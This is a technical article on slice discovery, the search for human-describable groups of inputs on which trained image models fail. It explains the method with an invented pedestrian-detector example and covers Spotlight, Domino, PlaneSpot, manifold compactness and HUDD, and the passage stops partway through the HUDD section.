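# Slice discovery: finding the groups of inputs on which a model fails and reusing them as tests

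## What a failure slice is, and how it reverses equivalence partitioning

Slice discovery evaluates a trained machine-learning model by searching its results on labelled test data for groups of inputs that share a property a person can describe and on which the model fails unusually often. Much of the work deals with image models, such as those that analyse X-rays or detect pedestrians. Images rarely come with notes on everything in them, so a group on which the model does poorly can easily go unnoticed. Once someone has found and checked such a group, it can serve as a fixed test for every later version of the model.

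In an invented example, a pedestrian detector runs on 10,000 labelled pedestrians and makes 500 errors, all of them misses. Three hundred of the pedestrians are partly hidden and appear at night, and the detector misses 90 of these.

| Group | Pedestrians | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden at night | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 410 | about 4.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

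The night group makes up 3% of the pedestrians but 18% of the errors. If the errors were spread evenly, about 15 would fall in that group. But the group is so small that it raises the overall error rate by less than one percentage point, so nobody who sees only the 5% rate would suspect a problem there.

Real detectors have gaps of this kind. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, examined a detector on BDD100k, a public driving dataset, after excluding the smallest pedestrians. The detector's overall error rate was about 5.7%, but its estimated error rate was 22% on one group containing 14% of the pedestrians. Occlusion (something hiding part of the person), skin colour and clothing colour appeared repeatedly in the descriptions of the weak groups.

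### Classes assumed in advance

Nobody can test a program on every possible input, so textbooks teach equivalence partitioning, in which the tester divides the inputs into classes whose members the program should all handle the same way, then tries one or a few members of each. ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, explains in its foundation syllabus, *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), that one test per class is enough because a defect exposed by one member should also be exposed by any other. If a ticket machine charges half price under 16, testing one 10-year-old and one 40-year-old covers it fairly well (plus some checks around the sixteenth birthday), because the code presumably branches on age and the tester can infer that branch from the specification. Even for ordinary software, though, ISTQB warns that it is often hard to know how a program will treat different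 values.

A neural network has no such branch to read, because nobody wrote a rule for pedestrians at night. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers until the outputs mostly matched the labels. The network can process two photographs quite differently even if a person would put them in the same category. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted images by a single pixel, in a way that mimics a slight turn of the camera. In then-leading models, the shift significantly changed the network's internal representation of about 40% of the test images. A changed representation need not lead to a wrong answer. Still, if such a small shift can change the representation significantly, there is little reason to expect uniform behaviour across a class as wide as "pedestrians at night".

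Testers of driving software tried to apply the idea anyway. *DeepTest* (2017) put two inputs in the same class if they had similar neuron coverage, a measure of which units in the network an input activates, on the assumption that the network behaves similarly on both. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, call this kind of grouping "believed equivalence". A class starts as an expert's judgement and lasts until a test contradicts it. In their example, experts group all images of straight roads in sunny weather, expecting the system to detect the vehicle ahead. The system then misses a white vehicle on a sunny, straight road covered in snow, so the engineers must either change the model or split the class.

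Splitting a class after a failure is already a step towards learning the classes from failures. But believed equivalence requires the same result for every member, and a model with a 5% error rate will fail on at least one member of almost any class of reasonable size. Testing one member per class does not solve this either. A tester who draws one pedestrian from the 300 in the night group has a 70% chance of seeing a correct detection. With three draws, all three detections are correct about a third of the time, and the class would pass.

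### Classes learned from failures

Slice discovery reverses the order of work. The tester first runs the model and records where it was right and wrong, then looks for classes in the pattern of errors. This makes sense if errors cluster, and there is some reason to think they do. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites earlier findings that failing inputs in ordinary software often lie close together, and that many of a network's wrong predictions share a cause. However, *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a recent discovery method, cautions that some of the groups such methods return are noise and do not reflect a systematic fault.

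*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave an early account of the choice between listing groups of inputs before testing and finding them afterwards from the model's failures. It uses the term "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's performance, and compares three ways of finding these subsets. In "schema completion", an expert lists the subclasses beforehand and labels them. This is close to equivalence partitioning and fails in the same way, because the expert can't list subclasses they haven't thought of. In "error auditing", a person looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. In the third method, an algorithm, usually a clustering algorithm, does this search and a person reviews the results.

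A slice is a group of inputs that share a property a person can describe, and a failure slice is one on which the model's error rate is clearly higher than on the rest of the data. The slicing function is the rule that decides whether, or how strongly, an input belongs to a slice. If the dataset records the right attributes, the rule can be a simple filter, such as "partly hidden and at night". Usually the dataset doesn't record them, so many methods work on an embedding, a vector of numbers that a neural network computes for an input. Inputs that the network treats as similar get vectors that are close together, and the slicing function is then roughly a region in the space of these vectors.

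*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) observes that training pushes deep networks to ignore nuisance variation, such as small differences in how a scanner acquired an image. If such a difference causes the failures, an embedding may hold little trace of it.

A tester who partitions inputs by specification can write a class for a situation that has never occurred, but slice discovery can find failures only in the data it is given. If none of the 10,000 pedestrians used a wheelchair, no method will report that the detector misses wheelchair users. Gannamaneni and colleagues list this among the limits of their own approach. So there is still a case for deriving tests from requirements, although Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) found in *RBT4DNN* that hardly anyone had explored this for neural networks.

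### The formal problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave the problem a precise form for classifiers. (Domino is also the name of their method, which clusters embeddings.) Every input $X$ has a label $Y$ and belongs or does not belong to each of $k$ true slices, which may overlap. Write $S^{(j)}=1$ if the input is in slice $j$ and $S^{(j)}=0$ if it is not. A model $h$ has degraded performance on slice $j$ when

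$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=0]-\epsilon .$$

Here $\ell$ is a performance score such as accuracy, so higher is better (elsewhere the letter often stands for a loss). The threshold $\epsilon$ depends on the application; their experiments used ten percentage points of accuracy. The invented detector finds 70% of the people in the night group and about 95.8% of everyone else, a gap of almost 26 points, so the group easily qualifies.

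The method receives the trained model and $n$ labelled examples. It does not receive the slices. It must return a set of slicing functions $\psi^{(1)},\dots,\psi^{(\hat k)}$, each of which maps an input and its label to 0 or 1. The output is a success if for every true slice $u$ there is some returned function $v$ with

$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big) > \beta .$$

More than a fraction $\beta$ of the inputs that the function picks out must belong to the true slice. If $\beta$ is 0.8 and a function picks out 100 pedestrians, at least 81 of them must be partly hidden at night.

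This condition sets no minimum for how much of the slice the function must recover, so a function that picks out ten of the 300 hidden pedestrians and nobody else would satisfy it. The condition also depends on the true slices, which nobody knows for a real model. Researchers can therefore check success only on a known failure group, meaning one that somebody labelled in advance and on which the model is known to fail.

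### Why a high error rate is not enough

Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that if the task were only to find a group whose error rate is far above average, a trivial solution would be to take every input the model got wrong. For the detector, that is a group of 500 pedestrians with an error rate of 100%. This group is useless because the tester already had the list of errors. Since membership depends on having failed, it also doesn't help predict which pedestrian the detector will miss next. The group fails the success condition because only 90 of the 500 (18%) are partly hidden at night.

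Actual methods can come close to this solution. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on a model meant to recognise people in celebrity portraits, the top slice held 64% of the images the model had missed. They thought a single concept was unlikely to explain so many errors, and that the slice was therefore unlikely to be much use to a developer.

The second requirement is therefore coherence, the degree to which the members of a slice share one describable property. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a random sample of misclassified images has a high error rate but usually no common description. They also describe a mistake that coherence alone does not prevent. If a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, and a method returns only the other 10%, the group is coherent,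 but the user will wrongly conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. The same problem arises in the pedestrian example if a method returns only the 90 missed people. "Partly hidden at night" describes them all, and their error rate is 100%, but the rate for everyone who fits that description is 30%. A description therefore needs testing on every input it fits, including those the model got right.

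Researchers have not agreed on how to measure coherence. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue that there was no proper measure that worked without extra information such as predefined slice labels, and they propose one based on the geometry of the data. *CB-SLICE* scores a slice by whether its members fail in the same way and how tightly they cluster in an embedding. *HiBug2* (2025) instead builds slices from named visual attributes. Geometric scores help rank candidate slices, but a person still has to inspect the slices, because a tight cluster may have no description people would recognise.

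### Three common causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published cases of failure slices and sorted them into three types by cause: rare subclasses, wrong labels and spurious correlations.

A rare subclass contributes little to the total error that training is meant to reduce, so the model may never learn it well. In a hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined in 2019, sensitivity (the share of real fractures that the model detects) was 98.1% overall but 91.1% for cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the fractures. However, a model doesn't always do worse on a rare subclass. In a second dataset, of limb X-rays, images with metal hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and the model did better on them than on the rest, presumably because metal is easy to see on an X-ray.

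Labels can also be worse in one part of the data than elsewhere. Annotators may disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or an automatic labelling rule may work only on images from one type of scanner. In the limb X-rays, the labels marked only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal, and the model performed poorly on that subclass. A tester should be careful with such slices because, if the test labels contain the same mistakes, some of the model's "errors" are correct answers.

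A spurious correlation is a link between a label and an incidental feature that holds in the training data but not in general. The standard example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors commonly insert to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied an existing model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present and found one in 80% of them.

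Their measure was the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model therefore did worse where detection matters more, since a lung with a drain is already under treatment and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Simple clustering found much of the same split without the radiologist's labels, with drains in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error one. The same procedure separated almost nothing on the limb X-rays.

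Later work supports the drain finding. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) applied slice discovery to chest X-rays and again identified drains as a shortcut. It also found that a performance gap between male and female patients was no longer significant once the data had balanced numbers of drains, which suggests that the shortcut had caused much of the gap. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still uses drains as the test case for a proposed remedy. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the broader problem in newer models, which have good average accuracy but fail on particular diagnoses. It also notes that the original X-ray collection has positive labels on some images taken after treatment, so the effect of drains may be hard to separate from the effect of wrong labels.

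Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also included features that are hard to see, a fourth factor that the later scheme leaves out. This factor probably matters for the pedestrian detector. Partly hidden people at night make up only 3% of the test data, and if they are as rare in the training data, collecting more examples should help. But a person behind a parked car in the dark also leaves few usable pixels in the image, and more training data won't restore the missing detail.

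## Clustering test inputs by embedding and error

Many slice discovery methods for images and text follow the same procedure. The tester runs the model on labelled data that it did not see in training and records each result. A neural network converts each input to an embedding, and the tester may then reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions. A clustering algorithm groups the inputs by their embeddings and some record of the model's errors. The tester then ranks the groups and, in each of the top few, looks for a property that the inputs share.

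The data must be new to the model because, as Yu and colleagues point out, deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. If a detector finds every pedestrian in its training images, there are no errors to cluster.

Combining the embedding with the errors is the awkward step. Ordinary clustering ignores errors, so it might group pedestrians by pose or by street even if neither affects the detector. A model's loss on an input is a number that grows as its output gets further from the label. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending this loss to the embedding as one more coordinate often fails to identify failure slices, probably because the other coordinates outweigh it. If an embedding has 512 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two random inputs averages 1,024, and a loss coordinate with the same variance adds only 2. The four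 methods below give the errors more influence.

### Spotlight: moving a weighted region

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one high-loss region of the embedding space at a time. Input $i$ has embedding $x_i$ and loss $\ell_i$. The spotlight has a centre $\mu$ and a precision $\tau$, and it gives each input the weight

$$k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\big).$$

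An input at the centre has weight 1, and the weight falls to zero at a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. With $\tau=0.25$ the radius is 2, and an input halfway to the edge has weight 0.75. The algorithm looks for the centre and precision that give the highest weighted average loss, subject to a minimum total weight $S$:

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\sum_i\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i k_i\ge S .$$

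Without the minimum, the best spotlight would shrink onto the single input with the highest loss. If the tester sets $S$ to 2% of the 10,000 pedestrians in the invented example, the total weight must reach 200. No weight exceeds 1, so the spotlight must cover at least 200 pedestrians. It could fit within the group of 300 who are partly hidden at night.

A strict limit is hard to handle with gradient methods, which improve a solution by small steps. d'Eon and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty that starts once the total weight drops below $S+w$, where $w$ is a safety margin:

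$$C\left(\frac{S+w-\sum_i k_i}{w}\right)^2 .$$

The penalty reaches $C$ when the total weight is exactly $S$, and $C$ is set to be large compared with typical losses. The search begins with a spotlight that covers the entire dataset. Over 5,000 steps the margin shrinks from $N-S$ (where $N$ is the number of inputs) to 5% of $S$, so the spotlight can narrow gradually. The wide start presumably makes the search less likely to settle on the first small patch of errors it finds, but it does not guarantee that the search ends at the best region.

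To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses it has already accounted for and runs again:

$$\ell_i'=\Big(1-\frac{k_i}{\max_j k_j}\Big)\ell_i .$$

The most heavily weighted input's loss drops to zero, while an input with half that weight keeps half of its loss. Every input stays in the dataset, so a later spotlight can overlap an earlier one.

In 2021, d'Eon and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that predicted perceived gender from photographs of faces. The first three spotlights showed faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow or partly covered. The next two showed Black faces in poor light and Asian faces. The algorithm had no labels for age or race. When they sorted the photographs by loss alone, those with the highest loss were a mix of blurred, badly lit and badly framed faces.

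The contrast was sharper on Amazon reviews. The model under test judged whether a review was positive and had been trained only on English sentences. The first spotlight fell on reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, such as complaints with a rating of four or five stars. Such reviews can be anywhere in the embedding space, so averaging over a region dilutes them. But d'Eon and colleagues describe their results on chest X-rays and on a question-answering model as more ambiguous.

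### Domino: a mixture over embeddings, labels and predictions

The usual classifier loss can be the same for a false alarm and a miss, so Spotlight may put both in one region. Domino keeps them apart by recording the label and the prediction as separate variables.

Domino assumes that the data came from $\bar k$ slices in the following way. Each input belongs to one slice, and slice $j$ contains a share $\pi_j$ of all inputs. Within a slice, the embeddings $z$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$. A share $a_j(y)$ of the slice's inputs has label $y$, and the model predicts $\hat y$ for a share $b_j(\hat y)$. Once the slice is known, the embedding, label and prediction are independent of one another. The algorithm fits all these quantities by maximising the log-likelihood

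$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar k}\pi_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;\big[a_j(y_i)\,b_j(\hat y_i)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much weight the labels and predictions get relative to the embedding. At $\gamma=0$ they have no effect, leaving an ordinary mixture of normal distributions over the embeddings. Suppose the model classified an image of a car as "not a car", and two slices of the same size fit the image's embedding and label equally well. In the first slice 90% of the predictions are "not a car", and in the second 60% are. At $\gamma=1$ the odds favour the first slice by 1.5 to 1. At $\gamma=10$, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used in their experiments, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. A high exponent is useful because the embedding still has 128 coordinates after compression, and each contributes a factor to the normal density.

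No formula gives the best fit directly, so Domino uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that repeats two steps. In the expectation step, the algorithm holds the slices fixed and calculates the probability $r_{ij}$ that input $i$ belongs to slice $j$:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,[a_j(y_i)b_j(\hat y_i)]^{\gamma}}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,[a_l(y_i)b_l(\hat y_i)]^{\gamma}} .$$

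In the maximization step, it holds these memberships fixed and recalculates the slices. With $n_j=\sum_i r_{ij}$,

$$\pi_j=\frac{n_j}{n},\qquad \mu_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i r_{ij}z_i,\qquad a_j(c)=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}r_{ij},\qquad b_j(c)=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i=c}r_{ij}.$$

The covariance is diagonal, and its entries are the weighted variances of the coordinates. These updates are weighted averages, and $\gamma$ affects them only through the memberships.

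The two steps never lower the likelihood, but they can stop at a local maximum, so the starting point matters. Eyuboglu and colleagues first started from an ordinary clustering of the embeddings, which produced slices that mixed false positives with correct detections. They now start each slice from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts every combination of label and prediction. A yes-or-no classifier's matrix has four cells, so with 25 slices at least six start in each cell. A little random noise stops slices that share a cell from being identical.

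The fitted mixture also includes slices on which the model does well, so Domino keeps the slices with the largest gap between labels and predictions, $\sum_c|b_j(c)-a_j(c)|$. If 80% of a slice's images are cars and the model calls only 30% of the images cars, the gap is 0.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "not a car", a total of 1. The gap can be zero even when the model gets every image in a slice wrong. If half the images are cars, such a model still predicts "car" half the time. Starting the fit from the confusion matrix makes such a slice less likely, because it encourages each slice to hold one type of error.

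In its last step, Domino describes each slice with a phrase. For photographs, it usually uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place an image near text that describes it. The algorithm averages the embeddings in a slice, weighted by membership, and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then returns the phrase from a prepared list whose embedding has the highest dot product with the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a slice of vintage trucks might be "a photo of a car", which describes the entire class.

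Domino can only return a phrase on the list. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the list came from the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, each placed in the template "a photo of". For celebrity portraits, a language model filled the gaps in about thirty templates. For chest X-rays, the list came from 159,830 texts in physicians' reports.

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues demonstrate the full procedure on a widely used image classifier that they turned into a car detector. The detector made 155 apparent errors on 50,000 images, though some of these were labelling mistakes. One slice held 15 images, mostly of cars that the model had missed or recognised with low confidence. The top descriptions for this slice suggested photographs taken from inside a car, and the images matched. Other slices showed vintage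 trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. One slice had no apparent theme, so even in the inventors' own demonstration, a person had to decide which slices to discard.

### PlaneSpot: clustering on a flat map

Clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions, so PlaneSpot, a method from Plumb and colleagues, reduces the embedding to two. It handles one class at a time, such as the images that contain a pedestrian. Within a class, the model is right when its confidence in that class is high and wrong or close to wrong when it is low.

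PlaneSpot takes the embedding from the model under test itself, using the values in its second-to-last layer. A technique called scvis then converts each embedding to a point on a flat map. Biologists first used scvis to identify cell types, which also involves finding small groups among many points in a high-dimensional space. PlaneSpot rescales both map coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds the model's confidence, multiplied by a weight $w$, as a third coordinate:

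$$R_i=\big(\bar s_{i1},\;\bar s_{i2},\;w\,h_i\big).$$

This resembles the failed attempt to append the loss to an embedding, except that the extra coordinate is added to two others instead of hundreds. Plumb and colleagues set $w$ to 0.025, so the confidence axis is at most a fortieth as long as the other two.

PlaneSpot then clusters the points by fitting a mixture of normal distributions. It chooses the number of clusters that gives the lowest Bayesian information criterion, $m\ln n-2\ln\hat L$, where $m$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ is the number of inputs and $\hat L$ is the likelihood of the best fit. In three dimensions, an extra cluster of unrestricted shape adds ten parameters, so with 1,000 inputs the log-likelihood would have to rise by about 35 before the criterion fell. A slice of only a few inputs may not improve the fit by that much, in which case it stays inside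 a larger cluster.

PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. With $e$ errors among $n$ inputs, the score is

$$\frac{e}{n}\times e=\frac{e^2}{n}.$$

| Cluster | Inputs | Errors | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 | 70% | 24.5 |
| B | 200 | 60 | 30% | 18 |

Cluster A ranks first although it has fewer errors than B. Ranking by number of errors alone would put B first and would tend to favour large clusters. If we ranked by error rate alone, a cluster with one input and one error would come above both, but the combined score gives that cluster only 1.

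A cluster can score high without having an above-average error rate, though. A cluster of 20,000 inputs with an ordinary 5% error rate has 1,000 errors and scores 50, well ahead of A. In the pedestrian example, the night group (90 errors among 300) scores 27. If everyone else were in a single cluster, it would score about 17 despite an error rate below the overall average. A tester should look at the error rate as well as the rank. The score also depends on how finely the algorithm divides the data. Splitting the night group evenly in two would give each half a score of 13.5, below the score for everyone else.

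### Manifold compactness: measuring coherence on a graph

Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot treat inputs as coherent if they lie close together in roughly round or oval regions. Yu and colleagues argue that this can be the wrong notion of closeness. High-dimensional data tends to lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions, called a manifold, and distance along the manifold may be more meaningful than straight-line distance. For example, two points on neighbouring turns of a coiled spring are close in a straight line but far apart along the wire.

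Their 2025 method approximates the surface with a graph. Each input links to the $k$ inputs with the nearest embeddings, with $k=10$ in their experiments. Set $q_{ij}=1$ if $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of $i$, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice $\hat S$ is

$$MC(\hat S)=\frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{i,j\in\hat S}q_{ij}.$$

One way to measure how closely a slice's inputs cluster is to count how many of each input's nearest neighbours are also in the slice, then average the counts. With ten neighbours, the average ranges from 0 to 10.

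To test their compactness measure, Yu and colleagues compared broad groups of celebrity portraits with narrower ones inside them, such as blond people and blond men. They expected the narrower groups to be more coherent. Compactness rose in every comparison. Variance, the usual measure of spread, should have fallen, but it rose from 36.2 for blond people to 39.6 for blond men. These results support the measure only if narrower groups really are more coherent, and blond men in these portraits might look more varied than blond people in general.

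The search gives each input a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises the total loss and the number of links together:

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n,\quad 0\le w_i\le1 .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of the data that the slice may take up, and $\lambda$ sets how much coherence counts relative to loss. A standard optimisation program solves for the weights, and the slice is the share $\alpha$ of inputs with the highest weights. Each input has exactly $k$ outgoing links, so for a slice of fixed size, more links inside the slice mean fewer leading out. The objective therefore also favours slices that are separate from the rest of the data.

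Adding an input to an existing slice raises the objective by that input's loss, plus $\lambda$ for every link between it and a member, in either direction. If $\lambda=1$, a pedestrian the detector found easily, with a loss of 0.1 and six links each way, adds 12.1. A missed pedestrian with a loss of 4 and no links adds only 4, so the first is the better addition under this objective. This is partly desirable because it keeps the slice from consisting only of misses. But if $\lambda$ is too high, the search returns a tight group on which the model does little worse than usual.

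To find more slices, the tester removes the first slice from the data and runs the search again. The output is a list of inputs rather than a rule, so Yu and colleagues train a small classifier on the embeddings to recognise members of a slice in new data, and use it as the slicing function.

The search needs only a loss for each input, so it also works on object detectors, whereas Domino and PlaneSpot need a classifier's predictions. On BDD100k, the driving dataset from the previous section, it returned a pedestrian slice whose sampled images were all taken at night. The detector's average precision (a detection score where higher is better) was 53.8% on this slice and 71.4% overall. Spotlight's slice had a similar score, 57.3%, but was much less compact. Randomly selected high-loss images had hardly anything in common.

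The compactness comparison isn't quite fair, because the new method maximises the quantity Yu and colleagues use to score it. They report that the method also does best on a benchmark with labelled failure groups, which is better evidence. A compact slice can still be hard to use. In the X-ray slices, the sampled images were all frontal views for ill patients and all side views for healthy ones. A radiologist would recognise either group at once but would still have to work out why the model fails on it.

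The method is also the slowest, taking 171 seconds on 16,811 portraits, compared with 93 for Spotlight, 45 for PlaneSpot and 26 for Domino. The extra time matters little for a test that runs once per model version.

### Which embedding to use

The embedding can come from the model under test or from an external network. The model's own embedding reflects how it processes the input, so kinds of image that it treats alike will probably be close together. Using this embedding helps when the model relies on a spurious correlation. A model that uses the chest drain to detect a collapsed lung has to represent the drain somehow, so cases with and without one are likely to separate. But a rare subclass that the model never learned to recognise may be scattered among the other inputs.

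An external network such as CLIP has learned from far more varied images and may separate that subclass. It also lets a tester examine a model that is available only through an online service, where the tester can't access the internal layers. Domino's text descriptions require an embedding that covers both images and words.

Experiments from 2022 support using either the model's own embedding or one from a separate network, depending on the data. For classifiers trained on natural photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP's embedding beat the classifier's own by nearly 15 percentage points in precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten strongest members that belong to the known failure group. BiT, a network trained on images without text, did equally well, so CLIP's advantage apparently didn't come from its training on text. That advantage was much smaller for failures caused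 by spurious correlations.

On artificial images of coloured squares and circles, however, Domino recovered 80% of the known failure groups when Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with the model's own embedding, up from 64%. They attribute this to CLIP's training on web images, which look more like ordinary photographs than like computer-drawn shapes. For the same reason, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate embeddings for chest X-rays and brain recordings, using the written reports that came with them.

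The choice among reasonable external networks may matter less. In 2025, Yu and colleagues ran their method on blond celebrities with three image networks, including an older one trained only on ImageNet. Each time, it returned a compact slice on which accuracy was between 29% and 34%, compared with 76% for blond people overall.

A poor embedding usually produces slices whose members have nothing in common, even after the tester gives the errors less weight. If the embedding scatters a failure group across the whole space, the group never appears as a slice, which is worse because the tester sees no sign of a problem. Running the search with both kinds of embedding is an easy precaution, and a group that appears with only one is still worth checking.

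PlaneSpot's results also depended on how the embedding was compressed. In the synthetic tests, it recovered about 85% of the known groups with either two or four dimensions, but only 53% with sixteen. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, recovered 70% in two dimensions, while the map-making technique t-SNE matched scvis. Low-dimensional maps are also useful because a person can look at them. Plumb and colleagues coloured such a map of photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, by the model's confidence. Earlier work had suggested that the model failed on tench without a person holding them. The map showed that it did well on fish in nets and worse on fish underwater. When they tested this on images from a web search, the model recognised 39 of 40 fish in nets and 35 of 40 underwater, a small difference in the expected direction.

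### Size, number of clusters and weight on error

Every method has a setting that controls the size or number of slices. d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlights from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest were too selective to show any common theme, and the largest were too broad. They settled on 2% for images, which a person can scan quickly, and 5% for text and film ratings, where they had to rely on summary statistics. On the invented detector, a 0.1% spotlight could cover ten missed pedestrians whose embeddings happen to be close together, while a 10% spotlight would have to include at least 700 people from outside the night group.

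If there are too few clusters, separate failure groups get merged, and the tester sees one cluster with two obvious themes. Plumb and colleagues found that such merging accounted for a large part of the failures of every method they tested. They examined ten cases in which PlaneSpot had merged groups. In eight, the groups were plainly separate on the map, so the clustering caused the error, not the embedding.

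Using too many clusters may split a single failure group into several clusters with similar descriptions, which a person can usually recombine. On a model that detects neckties, for instance, pictures of cats wearing ties were in a different cluster from other pictures of ties without people. Using too many clusters can also produce very small ones, which are more misleading because their error rates depend heavily on chance. If errors occur at random at a rate of 5%, a cluster of five inputs has about a 2% chance of containing at least two errors. If 10,000 inputs are divided into 2,000 such clusters, about 45 will have an error rate of 40% or more by chance. PlaneSpot's score puts these near the bottom, since two errors among five inputs score only 0.8, but a ranking by error rate would put them at the top.

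The weight on error is $\gamma$ in Domino and $w$ in PlaneSpot, and lowering $\lambda$ in the compactness method has the same effect as raising either. If the weight is too low, the slices are coherent but the model does no worse on them than elsewhere. If it is too high, the slices group mistakes that have nothing else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering $\gamma$ when slices look incoherent and raising it when the model doesn't underperform on them. Their demonstration used 40 for the car detector and 20 for a second example, so a value of 10 is only a starting point. The earlier slice in which Domino collected 64% of a model's missed portraits might have been a reason to lower $\gamma$.

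Plumb and colleagues used 20 synthetic test cases to measure how much these settings matter. The table gives the share of known failure groups that each method recovered.

| Setting | Low value | Best value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight: minimum size | 49% (at 0.5% of the data) | 88% (at 1% or 2%) | 48% (at 4%) |
| Domino: $\gamma$ | 48% (at 5) | 72% (at 10) | 60% (at 20) |
| PlaneSpot: $w$ | 57% (at 0) | 95% (at 0.025) | 87% (at 0.1) |

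Halving or doubling a setting could make Spotlight lose almost half of the groups. PlaneSpot performed far better with too much weight on confidence than with none. Spotlight recovered 88% of the groups overall with a minimum size of either 1% or 2%, but the two settings performed quite differently depending on how narrowly a group was defined. A model with both broad and narrow failure slices may have no single best setting, so it is worth running the search at several.

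Plumb and colleagues could compute these figures only because they had planted the failure groups themselves. On a real model the groups are unknown, so the tester can't choose settings this way. Yu and colleagues partly solve this problem for $\lambda$. They split the held-out data in half, search one half with several values of $\lambda$ and apply each resulting slicing function to the other half. They discard any value that gives a slice whose accuracy is less than 15 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy, and keep the most compact slice that remains.

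They have no such procedure for the size limit $\alpha$, which they set from experience at 5% for datasets with fewer than 5,000 inputs and 1% for larger ones. On the blond portraits, a limit of 0.5% gave a slice with almost no compactness. With a limit of 30%, the model's accuracy on the slice was 68%, not far below its 76% on all blond people.

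## Grouping failures by their cause

Methods that cluster embeddings group inputs that a network treats as similar. But a model can fail on similar inputs for different reasons, which may need different repairs. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hip-fracture model used at a new hospital. The model may get some X-rays wrong because it relied on a trace that the old hospital's scanner left in the images, and others because the patients differ from those in its training data. X-rays from the two groups might look much the same, so Wang, Adebayo and colleagues require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason".

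A tester can't directly observe why a model failed on an input, so these methods use a measurable proxy for the cause. HUDD uses the internal units that contributed to the wrong output, InfEmbed uses the training examples that shaped the prediction, and CB-SLICE uses the named concepts the prediction depended on.

### HUDD: clustering relevance heatmaps

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) comes from software engineering for cars, where safety standards such as ISO 26262 require engineers to identify the situations in which a system might be unsafe. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed HUDD with IEE, a maker of in-car sensors, to find such situations among the images that a network gets wrong. They describe it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020).

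For each failing image, HUDD measures how much every unit in the network contributed to the output. It starts from the output score and passes this "relevance" backwards, one layer at a time. A unit $l$ with relevance $R_l$ divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions $z_{il}$:

$$R_i=\sum_l\frac{z_{il}}{\sum_k z_{kl}}\,R_l .$$

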